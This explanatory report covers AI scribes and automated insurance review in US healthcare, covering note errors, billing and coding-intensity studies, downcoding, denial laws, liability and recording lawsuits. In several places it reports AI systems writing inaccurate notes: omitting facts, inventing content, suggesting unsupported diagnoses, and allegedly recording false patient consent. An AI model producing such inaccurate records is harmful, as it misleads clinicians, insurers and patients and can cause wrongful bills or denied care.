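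Fox and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version on 261 notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those with no known error. About 15% of these scribes' notes had a confirmed omission. If the rest resembled the notes with no known error, the checker would flag about 27 of every 100 notes, and 8 of those 27 would have a confirmed omission. Some of the other 19 might contain real errors that the strict standard excluded. Even so, doctors who find that most warnings are false may start to ignore them.

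The method also did badly with invented content. In one small test, it flagged only 3 of 20 notes with added or altered facts, so a hospital would need a separate check for such errors. Software is already better at that task. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that, when given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

Random audits can show how many errors reach the record, although they won't prevent any particular one. An audit need not take long. Doctors in the Davis pilot spent a median of 38 seconds on the rating form, not counting the time spent reading the note. Taylor suggests also tracking the share of drafts that doctors leave unedited, since a rise could mean they are checking less carefully.

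An independent auditor would be better than a doctor who audits her own notes, because she may miss the same error twice. The auditor would need the transcript and the recording, so the hospital would have to keep a sample of both. Neither the NYU study nor the experiment with patients' messages tested whether access to recordings helps doctors catch more errors before they sign.

Raka and colleagues propose training future doctors on simulated visits where the AI notes contain planted errors. A hospital could use the same exercise to measure how many errors its own clinicians catch, without putting false information in a real patient's record. The researchers have not yet tested whether the training works.

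### Insurance reviewers

Insurance reviewers need the same four things as clinicians who sign notes, but may have fewer of them. Cigna reportedly signed off decisions in batches, leaving no time to consult a source. naviHealth reportedly set a target for lengths of stay, which could have discouraged staff from disagreeing with the software.

It is also harder for the insurer's reviewer to check a summary against its source. Suppose the physiotherapist's letter is on page 30 of the file that Joan's clinic sends, and the insurer's software misses it. The reviewer sees "no record of physiotherapy" in the summary. Joan's doctor would know this was wrong, but the reviewer can find out only by reading the file as far as page 30.

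Physicians' approval figures from the Texas part of Medicare's pilot show that reviewers don't always follow the software, but they don't show how many wrongful refusals the reviewers missed.

The catch rates in this section come from clinicians who checked notes, reports, summaries or messages, so they can't be applied to an insurer's medical directors. An insurer could measure its own rate by taking old requests that independent doctors have already judged, attaching a wrong recommendation to some, and counting how often reviewers correct it. A second group of reviewers would judge the same requests with no recommendation. If both groups wrongly refused the same share, the cause would be something other than automation bias, such as unclear criteria or too little time. The test should use complete files of realistic length, because a one-page summary would spare reviewers the work of finding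 evidence such as a physiotherapist's letter.

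## Who pays more and who pays less when billing and claims review are automated?

A more detailed note can raise the price of a visit even when the patient receives the same care. The clinic gains first, while insurers, employers, taxpayers and patients bear the cost. Insurers then use their own software to cut payments, which can hurt clinics that never gained from AI.

### How a fuller note raises a bill

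For an ordinary US clinic visit, the billing code depends on either the total time the doctor spent or the difficulty of the medical decisions. Suppose Joan's doctor treats her back pain and also decides to keep her on the blood thinner for her irregular heartbeat. If the note covers only the back pain, it may support code 99213. If an AI scribe also records the blood thinner decision, the note may support 99214, the next code up.

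Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* gives a similar explanation from Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinical software at the health system FMOL Health. He says exhausted doctors often document only enough to justify a mid-level visit, whereas an AI scribe documents everything.

The price difference between neighbouring codes varies by insurer and place. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by a health data company, uses $10 to $40 as an illustration. If a clinic has 10,000 return visits a year and a scribe moves ten in every hundred from 99213 to 99214, the added cost at $40 each is:

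10,000 × 10% × $40 = $40,000

At $10 each it is $10,000. Either way, nobody has had an extra test or a longer appointment.

Insurers usually pay hospitals a set price for each type of stay, and a secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move the stay into a more expensive group. In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses increase what the government pays the plan, and doctors share in that money only if their contracts with the plan provide for it (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). An insurer can therefore lose money from fuller notes in its employer plans but make money from them in Medicare Advantage.

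### How much more doctors with scribes bill

The best evidence on visits comes from UCSF. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 doctors from January 2023 to April 2025, and 698 of them adopted a scribe. They compared the change in adopters' billing with the change among the other doctors over the same period. By that measure, adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units (the points Medicare uses to price services) a week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, that is $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims.

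Higher codes probably explain less than half of this. The units billed per visit rose by only 0.04, or 0.8 a week for a doctor with 20 weekly visits. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and those patients received care they might otherwise have waited for.

Billing in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it more likely that the scribes caused the difference. But the doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have been planning to see more patients anyway. The study also can't show whether the higher codes were accurate.

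The JAMA study of five health systems found a smaller gain of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. Scribe companies advertise much larger gains. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with insurers, health systems and technology companies, cites a case study of Suki's scribe in which revenue rose by $1,004 a month per clinician. Companies first promoted scribes as a way to save doctors time and now also promote them as a way to raise revenue, according to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026).

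Trilliant Health looked at six large health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of return visits billed under the top two codes, 99214 and 99215, rose by 7 to 12 percentage points at each system. For new patients, the share under the equivalent codes rose by 12 to 20 points.

These figures are weak evidence of the effect of scribes, because the study has no comparison group and much of the period came before scribes were common. In 2021 new rules made the code depend less on the patient's history and examination and more on decisions or time, which could have shifted billing everywhere. Trilliant's earlier research found that 99214 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits at doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems may therefore have happened without AI.

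### What the Blue Cross studies found

The largest estimates come from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026), Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, working for the insurers' data company Blue Health Intelligence, studied hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. They compared spending in 2024–25 with what the plans would have spent if the share of stays coded as complex had remained at its 2022–23 level.

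About a fifth of the 9% rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024 has been attributed to more intense coding. The method behind this estimate removes the effect of price increases, but it counts any rise in complexity as coding, even if patients were sicker. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI from older trends. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that more intense coding of hospital stays added $14.6 billion to payments in 2019, before hospitals had today's AI scribes.

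The increase was uneven. At the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose by 13 percentage points in three years, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points elsewhere. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers picked the first group for its growth. But the size of the gap still needs an explanation, since patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker at only some hospitals.

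Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion.

| Hospitals | Maternity stays with the anaemia code, 2022 to 2025 | Maternity stays with a transfusion, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The first group started with about half as many anaemia codes as the others, so part of its increase may have corrected earlier under-coding. But it rose to 12.3%, and catching up with the others would have taken it only to about 8%. Transfusions also rose by half in these hospitals, from a very low base, while anaemia codes tripled.

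One insurer checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria for anaemia. This is the most direct evidence that a hospital billed for illness its patients didn't have, but the insurer chose an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result. The evidence that AI played a role is indirect, because Wennberg and colleagues inferred it from the timing and from companies' announcements.

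The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts the cost at about $663 million for hospital stays, which "may be tied" to AI, and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, which "may be linked" to more aggressive coding. Wennberg and colleagues' report covers only hospital stays, so it doesn't explain how the association reached the outpatient figure. The association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* describes the combined $2.3 billion as a nationwide estimate.

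In September the association published a second study, which Niasse (2026) describes in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The study found that more intense hospital coding cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The two studies overlap, so their totals can't be added. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the $942 million comes to less than $5 per person a year.

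The second study also suggests how AI could be involved. In Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association says some of these diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which software finds easily. A program could detect one low blood count after bowel surgery and suggest a diagnosis of anaemia, even if the doctor had seen the result and thought it unimportant.

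### Sicker patients, better notes or inflated bills?

Insurers argue that bills have risen faster than the amount of care provided. Sicker patients should be getting more treatment, but Blue Cross found no matching increase in transfusions when anaemia diagnoses rose after bowel surgery.

The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and have more chronic illness, and that simpler cases have moved out of hospital. It adds that AI makes coding more accurate and that people still check the codes. In *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance staff, Shawn Stack objects to using transfusions as a test, because doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or simply monitor it. A patient can indeed have anaemia without needing a transfusion, but this doesn't explain the failed chart audit.

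The hospitals' evidence also has a weakness. The American Hospital Association cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals calculate the index from the payment groups of their stays, and those groups depend on the disputed codes. The index would therefore rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded more.

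Insurers save money if regulators or the public decide that the codes are inflated, hospitals earn more if the codes stand, and the companies that make the tools also have an interest. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the toolmakers blame the billing system and say their products correct years of under-documentation. Insurers have faced similar accusations of inflated coding over Medicare Advantage. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that intense coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans.

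An audit could settle much of this, but old clinic notes won't be enough because they leave out any work the doctor did but didn't write down. A fairer test would record new visits with the patients' consent and have both the doctor and a scribe write a note for each one. Coders would choose a billing code from each note without knowing who wrote it. Independent experts would then decide which code the recording supports.

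| Code from doctor's note | Code from scribe's note | Code the recording supports | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99213 | 99214 | 99214 | The doctor's note led to under-billing |
| 99213 | 99214 | 99213 | The scribe's note led to over-billing |

For hospital stays, reviewers could use existing records, because test results and drug charts show whether a patient had anaemia and what doctors did about it. They would need random samples of these records from before and after each hospital adopted AI, and from hospitals that never adopted it.

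Even if an audit confirms that 99214 is the correct code for Joan's visit, her insurer will pay more for the same care than it did when her doctor wrote shorter notes, and people can still dispute whether it should. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, asks whether the billing rules need to change. Participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop generally supported lowering prices to offset the rise in coding intensity.

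### Downcoding and appeals

Many insurers now use claim edits, automatic rules that change or reject a claim before payment, instead of waiting for an audit. According to Dai and colleagues, since October 2025 Cigna has paid many visits billed at the top two levels as if they were one level lower, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. Other insurers look for doctors who bill more high-level visits than their peers. Advisory Board puts the average cut at about $50 a visit.

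The American Hospital Association complains that these edits often reduce payment without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. If so, the edits reduce payment for accurate claims as well as inflated ones. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected and state regulators began to examine them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

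Clinics also use AI to write appeals against these cuts and against refusals to authorise care. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, encourages patients to do the same. If an appeal takes minutes instead of hours, people will contest smaller sums, and insurers will have more appeals to answer.

### How both sides can spend more and gain nothing

Suppose the clinic whose scribe adds $40,000 a year to its bills pays $10,000 for the software. Its insurer can spend $10,000 on software that reverses the whole increase. If the clinic had no software, the insurer's program would still wrongly cut $20,000 from the clinic's valid claims.

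| Who buys software | Clinic | Insurer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Clinic only | +$30,000 | −$40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Insurer only | −$20,000 | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Both | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$20,000 |

Each side does better by buying, whatever the other side does. But once both have bought, the clinic receives the same payments as before and each side is $10,000 worse off. They will try to recover that money through higher prices and premiums. The example leaves out the relief scribes give tired doctors, which alone may justify the clinic's purchase.

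Prior authorisation can follow the same pattern. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites estimates that each round of a request costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a clinic $20 to $30, or about $70 together. If AI halves that to $35 but a request takes three rounds instead of one, the total rises to $105. Several workshop participants said they had seen such "bot wars", and one clinician complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions". These are impressions from a private meeting, but the institute also found no evidence that automation had lowered the average cost of a request once the price of the software was included.

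Automation can save money when insurers and providers use it to agree on requirements earlier. Optum reported that its own software for drug authorisations cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68% in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic.

Individual companies may save a lot even if the system as a whole doesn't. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million. Patients benefit only if competition forces companies to lower their prices. According to Axios, a few large companies dominate many American health markets, so they may keep much of the saving as profit.

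### Which patients pay

A patient's share of a higher bill depends on her insurance. Suppose a more detailed note adds $40 to the price of a visit.

| Patient's cover | Patient pays at once | Insurer pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't yet met a high deductible | $40 | $0 |
| Pays 20% of each bill | $8 | $32 |
| Pays a fixed fee per visit | $0 | $40 |

A deductible is the amount a patient must spend in a year before the insurer starts to pay. A $40 charge paid under the deductible takes a larger share of a cleaner's income than a lawyer's, and may lead the cleaner to skip the next appointment. The insurer later recovers its share of the bill from everyone in the plan through premiums. Workers on the same employer plan often pay the same premium whatever they earn, so an increase also takes the largest share of income from the lowest paid.

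Downcoding can reduce these costs. If the insurer lowers the visit's code back to 99213, a patient who hasn't met her deductible also saves the $40, as long as the clinic's contract bars it from billing her for the difference. A refused authorisation, by contrast, can leave a patient without treatment.

None of the billing studies reports results by patients' income, race or disability, so they can't show whether more intense coding costs some groups more than others. The evidence on unequal denials is also limited. The high refusal rate for nursing home residents, many of whom are disabled, may reflect coverage policy, and the experiment in which race affected GPT-4o's decisions didn't test a real insurer's system.

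AI tools for writing appeals may widen the gap between patients, because they don't help someone who doesn't know she can appeal or is too ill to start. AI-written appeals would be fairer if clinics prepared them for every patient with a good case, instead of leaving patients to find the tools themselves.

### Small practices and large systems

Large health systems have the staff and money to adopt scribes and adjust them to the billing rules. GAO warns that small practices and poorly funded clinics may not be able to afford the software or the technical support. Federal data cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute suggest that hospitals without such tools are more often small, rural or independent.

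Providers can lose money even if their own billing never changes. Suppose an insurer pays a large system $9 million a year and a group of small practices $1 million. The large system's new software raises its bills by 3%, or $270,000. To bring total spending back to $10 million, the insurer cuts the prices it pays all providers by about 2.6%.

| | Before | After coding rises | After the price cut |
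|---|---|---|---|
| Large system | $9,000,000 | $9,270,000 | $9,026,000 |
| Small practices | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $974,000 |

The insurer spends the same as before, but about $26,000 has moved from the small practices to the large system. Dai and colleagues warn of this outcome for late adopters, which miss the early gains and then have to accept the lower prices. Patients of these practices could lose too if a practice shortens its hours or closes.

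Free products may narrow the gap. The doctors' network Doximity offers a free scribe, which would save a small practice the subscription fee. But Dai and colleagues expect suppliers to compete increasingly on what their products do after transcription, including support for higher billing codes, and a free product may do less of this.

Insurers could also avoid across-the-board cuts by lowering the price of high-level visits only at practices whose coding suddenly rises, as proposed at the Peterson workshop. That would protect practices whose coding hasn't changed, but it would penalise a doctor whose old notes were too short and whose new ones are correct.

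## Who is answerable when an automated denial or note causes harm?

In American law, insurers are responsible for their denials and clinicians for the notes they sign, whatever software they used. How much an injured patient can recover depends heavily on who insures them, and the records that would show what went wrong may be gone by the time the patient sues.

### Federal rules for Medicare Advantage

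A Medicare Advantage plan must judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan refuses care on medical grounds. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) explain in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that plans may use AI to assist with these decisions, but not a tool that relies on data that leave out the patient's circumstances. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, a plan can't end a nursing stay just because software predicted that the patient would be ready to leave, and must assess her condition first. This example resembles the allegations about nH Predict.

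CMS enforces these rules through audits, fines and limits on enrolment. Patients can appeal a denial, but they generally can't sue a plan for breaking the rules. The rules set no minimum time for a review, so it may be hard to tell from the records whether a doctor read the file or spent only a few seconds on the case.

### State laws against denial by AI alone

In April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. Other states have passed laws that aren't in that count. They include Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota, listed in Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), and Iowa, listed in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

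These laws apply to state-regulated insurers, and state insurance departments usually enforce them. In California, a separate department regulates most health plans.

| What the law requires | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews or makes each medical denial | California, Maryland, Nebraska, Washington, Georgia (from 2027) | A reviewer who accepts every recommendation may still comply |
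| The reviewer uses independent judgement | Arizona, Utah (from 2027) | It is hard to prove what the reviewer relied on |
| Automated systems don't make any part of a denial | Texas | An AI summary may influence a denial without counting as part of it |
| A person reads the record before the insurer downcodes a claim | Indiana, Illinois (from 2028) | Indiana's rule covers only cuts based on medical necessity |
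| The insurer reports its use of AI | Maryland, Washington, Utah (from 2027) | Reports don't show whether a denial was wrong |

Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Earlier versions of the bill focused on AI, according to the American Medical Association, but the final law doesn't depend on a definition of AI. It therefore also applies to a doctor who signs whatever a nurse or contractor suggests.

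Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both chambers with no votes against, is more detailed. It requires the reviewer to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history, and requires the denial letter to give the credentials of whoever had clinical oversight. It also lets the insurance commissioner audit the insurer's AI policies.

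The bill defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which would probably leave out simple if-then rules. Another sentence covers these by banning the use of any algorithm to deny care on medical grounds without human review. But the bill's requirements apply only to prior authorisation, so they would not cover a tool like PxDx, which checks claims after treatment. They also leave out the private plans that run Medicaid, although the legislature says it intends to add them as soon as feasible.

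If Joan has a Medicare Advantage plan, none of these state laws is likely to help her, because federal Medicare law usually overrides them.

### Why many employer plans are exempt

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) lets a company with workers in several states run one benefit plan under one set of rules. It overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. If an employer buys a policy, the state can regulate the insurer that sells it. But if the employer pays the claims itself, the state can't treat the plan as an insurer, so the state's AI law doesn't protect the workers, even if the same insurer reviews their requests with the same software. For about two-thirds of Americans with cover through their own employer, the employer pays the claims.

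Federal rules give these workers some protection. If a worker appeals a medical denial, the plan must consult a health professional who took no part in the original decision. The worker can also get free copies of the documents relevant to her claim. But these rules don't require a clinician to review the original denial, and many people never appeal.

ERISA also limits what an injured patient can recover. In Aetna Health v. Davila (2004), the Supreme Court held that ERISA blocks state-law claims for injuries caused by a plan's refusal to cover care, even when the employer bought the policy. The patient can usually recover only the refused benefit and perhaps her legal costs. If a plan wrongly refuses a $1,000 scan and the delay leaves her unable to work, the plan may owe her only the $1,000.

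### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

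Its main target so far has been a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the law. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. The new law therefore has little to do with medical denials. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of burdensome state laws by March, but Manatt Health reported in July that it had not done so.

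In Congress, a House draft from June would for three years override state laws on AI model development, but explicitly spare laws on how people use the models. A Senate draft would override state AI laws more broadly (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats' victory in the November elections has upended Republican plans for an override, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

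The state laws on denials therefore remained in force in early December 2026, and they may be harder to override than other AI laws. The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 prevents a general federal law from displacing state insurance regulation unless that federal law specifically relates to insurance. A law like Arizona's might also survive an override of AI laws because it regulates the medical director's judgement.

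### Who answers for a false note

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused an injury. A clinician who signs a software-drafted note makes it her own statement. She was usually present at the visit and could have corrected the draft, so saying that the software wrote it is a weak defence.

A doctor who signs a false note isn't automatically negligent. Clinicians in experiments missed many errors even when they knew they were checking for them, so she could argue that a careful colleague might have missed the same one. That would be harder to argue if the record system showed that she signed a two-page draft five seconds after opening it.

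A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of clinicians it employs. It may also be negligent itself if it bought an AI scribe without testing it, ignored reports that the scribe left allergies out of notes, or booked so many patients that nobody could check the drafts.

Scribe companies try to limit their liability by contract. They commonly warn that drafts may contain errors, require a clinician to review them, and cap what the company can owe, often at roughly the fees the customer has paid in a year. If a clinic pays $10,000 a year for a scribe and owes an injured patient $500,000, it could recover at most $10,000 from the company under such a cap, leaving at least $490,000 for the clinic and its malpractice insurer to pay.

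The patient never signed that contract, so she can try to sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. Courts have not settled how far product liability law applies to this kind of software. The company would also argue that it is not legally responsible for the injury because the doctor failed to correct the draft. According to Manatt Health, one state bill would stop AI companies from using that argument, and another would extend malpractice law to excessive reliance on AI. States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, but none had become law by July.

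No court seems to have published a malpractice judgment that depended on an AI-written note, or a false-billing judgment over one. The False Claims Act, which punishes false bills to the US government, could apply to such notes. It covers people who recklessly disregard the truth as well as those who lie, so a clinic could be at risk if it bills Medicare for every diagnosis its software suggests and checks none of them.

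Software companies can be liable under this law too, not just the clinics that send the bills. In a 2017 case that didn't involve AI, eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic record systems, paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its product and so caused its customers to submit false claims.

### Which tools count as medical devices

Device regulators can require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, but most tools in this field are outside their authority or in the lowest-risk category.

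A 2016 US law doesn't count administrative software, such as software for claims, billing and deciding eligibility for health benefits, as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't check whether prior authorisation software is accurate. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA updated its guidance on this second exclusion in January 2026. A scribe that only drafts a note generally needs no FDA clearance, but one that analyses the conversation to suggest a diagnosis might. Manatt Health reports that the FDA has cleared a product from UpDoc that talks directly to patients and adjusts their medication within limits set by a clinician.

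Under NHS England's guidance of April 2025, software that uses generative AI to summarise a conversation is probably a medical device, while software that only produces a transcript, which a clinician can easily check, probably isn't. The maker of summarising software must therefore register it with the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, as at least Class I. Makers of most Class I products declare that the products meet the rules, without an outside assessment. Under the guidance, NHS organisations must also assess clinical safety and data protection, and they may still be liable for harm from the product.

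The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as keeping logs and allowing effective human oversight. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A tool that refuses publicly funded treatment could be high-risk, while a scribe that only documents a visit might not be. The Act also lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't mention private insurers' review of claims. The requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

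### Lawsuits over recording patients

Patients have sued several American health organisations for recording them without consent. Most of these cases concern Abridge, the scribe used in the Wisconsin trial.

| Defendants | Court | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Heartland Dental and RingCentral | Federal, Illinois | Wiretapping claim dismissed, January 2026 |
| Sharp HealthCare | State, California | Open in April 2026 |
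| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Federal, California | Filed in April 2026 |
| Allegheny Health Network, Highmark Health and Abridge | Pennsylvania | Recently filed in November 2026 |
| Dayton Children's Hospital | Federal | Hospital disputed the claims in November 2026 |

The most damaging allegation comes from patients of Sharp, in San Diego, who accuse it of falsely documenting that they had agreed to be recorded (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). If an AI scribe wrote those statements, it would have produced false evidence of consent to its own use. Abridge gives clinicians a script for asking permission, according to eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, so the dispute may depend on whether they used it.

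HIPAA doesn't settle these cases. According to the HIPAA Journal, the law doesn't require consent when a scribe company processes a visit for a clinic under a suitable contract, and the Sutter lawsuit doesn't allege a HIPAA violation. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) reports that the patients rely instead on other laws, including California's privacy and medical confidentiality acts and the federal Wiretap Act.

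Federal law usually allows a recording if one person in the conversation, such as the doctor, agrees. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone's consent. The patients also have to show that the scribe company was an outside listener rather than a tool of the clinic, like a tape recorder. This is easier to show if the company can use the conversations for its own purposes. The Dayton lawsuit alleges that Abridge did so to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

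California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so 10,000 illegally recorded visits could lead to $50 million in damages. Alston & Bird notes that patients have used such damages to obtain settlements from hospitals over website tracking. A ruling outside healthcare suggests that some patients' claims over recorded visits may also survive. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let people recorded in online meetings by Otter.ai's notetaker pursue claims of eavesdropping, but dismissed other claims (Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026)).

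### Joan's case, from the visit to the injury

Suppose Joan's denial is not quickly reversed on appeal. The scribe leaves her physiotherapy out of the draft note, and her doctor signs it. The insurer's software finds no mention of physiotherapy and marks the criterion as unmet. A medical director confirms the denial. The clinic is slow to appeal, and Joan has her scan seven weeks late. By then the pressure on the nerve has left her foot permanently weak.

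Everyone involved has a defence:

| Party | Defence | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe company | The doctor had agreed to check every draft | Recording, transcript, unedited draft |
| Doctor | A careful doctor could have missed the omission | Log of her edits and the time she took |
| Clinic | It chose a good product and trained its staff | Earlier error reports, audits, appointment schedule |
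| Insurer | The request contained no proof of physiotherapy | The file as it arrived, the software's output, any request for more documents |
| Medical director | The decision followed the criteria | Pages opened, time spent, written reasons |

Fault depends mostly on what was in the file the insurer received. If the physiotherapist's letter was on page 30, the insurer had the evidence it needed, and the scribe's omission may have made little difference. If the letter was missing, the clinic is more at fault, though the insurer could have asked for it. Washington's law requires the insurers it covers to ask for missing information within one day if an electronic request lacks what is needed for a decision.

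The recording could change the picture again. If Joan never mentioned the physiotherapy, the scribe omitted nothing.

Joan must also prove that the delay caused the weakness. Doctors' examinations during the seven weeks could show when the weakness began, and independent surgeons could judge whether an earlier operation would have prevented it. Without that evidence, she might lose even if she proves that several people made mistakes.

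If she proves it, she could seek full damages from her doctor. What she can recover from the insurer depends on her cover. Under an employer plan, she may recover only the cost of the scan. Under a Medicare Advantage plan, federal law would probably block many claims for her injury, though she might argue that the plan broke a promise about who makes decisions, as the patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana do. If she bought her own policy, some states would let her seek damages for an unreasonable denial. The doctor could therefore pay for much of the harm even if the medical director ignored page 30.

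Joan may also struggle to get the evidence. A Washington judge ruled that a patient had no right to the audio of their visit because it served an administrative purpose, like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states. During a lawsuit, a court can order the other side to disclose records, but only if they still exist. Scribe companies may delete recordings within months, while patients often have two years or more to sue for malpractice. Joan's lawyer should therefore write to the clinic, the scribe company and the insurer at once, because organisations generally have to keep relevant records once they expect a lawsuit.

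### Proposed remedies

From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to tell patients, providers and the state whether they use AI to review requests. Louisiana and Rhode Island already require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. Disclosure is easy, but if nearly every insurer and clinic uses AI, patients will see the same notice everywhere and learn little from it. A denial letter would be more useful if it gave the software's specific finding, such as "no record of physiotherapy", so that Joan's clinic would know exactly what to send.

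Maryland now requires insurers to report their denials every quarter, including the type of service and whether they used AI or other software. Its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. Washington will collect the number of denials made with the help of AI. Insurers can object that a high denial rate may reflect the requests they receive rather than bad decisions, and they may also disagree about what counts as help from AI. Published error figures for AI scribes would mislead buyers unless every company counted errors the same way. Published data are therefore more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for establishing fault.

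An outside auditor who reads a random sample of files can find wrong denials that nobody appealed. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect insurers' automated systems at any time. A similar bill in Oklahoma would in effect make insurers keep the records that audits need, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*. Audits cost money, regulators may lack clinicians to carry them out, and companies worry about trade secrets. Small random samples would limit the cost, and confidential inspections would protect the secrets. An insurer shouldn't choose its own auditor, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

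Joan's case would be much easier to resolve if the clinic had kept the recording and the insurer had kept its software's output. The main objection to keeping such records is the risk to patients' privacy, which is greatest for recordings. The lawsuits over consent also give hospitals a reason to delete recordings quickly. Logs of edits, recommendations and review times are less intrusive and would answer many of the questions in Joan's case. Lawmakers could require organisations to keep these logs for as long as a patient can sue, and let patients choose whether the clinic keeps the audio.

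**Vendor liability.** A doctor can correct one note, but only the scribe company can stop its software from making the same mistake in thousands of others. Making the company pay for some of the harm would give it a stronger reason to do so. Companies can reply that they don't control how carefully clinicians read the drafts, and that liability could raise prices or drive out small suppliers. Doctors might also check less if they expected the company to pay, though sharing liability would reduce that risk. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers and users of AI jointly answerable for harm they could reasonably foresee, and would let injured people sue. A court would still need the scribe's unedited draft and the log of her doctor's changes to divide the blame in Joan's case.
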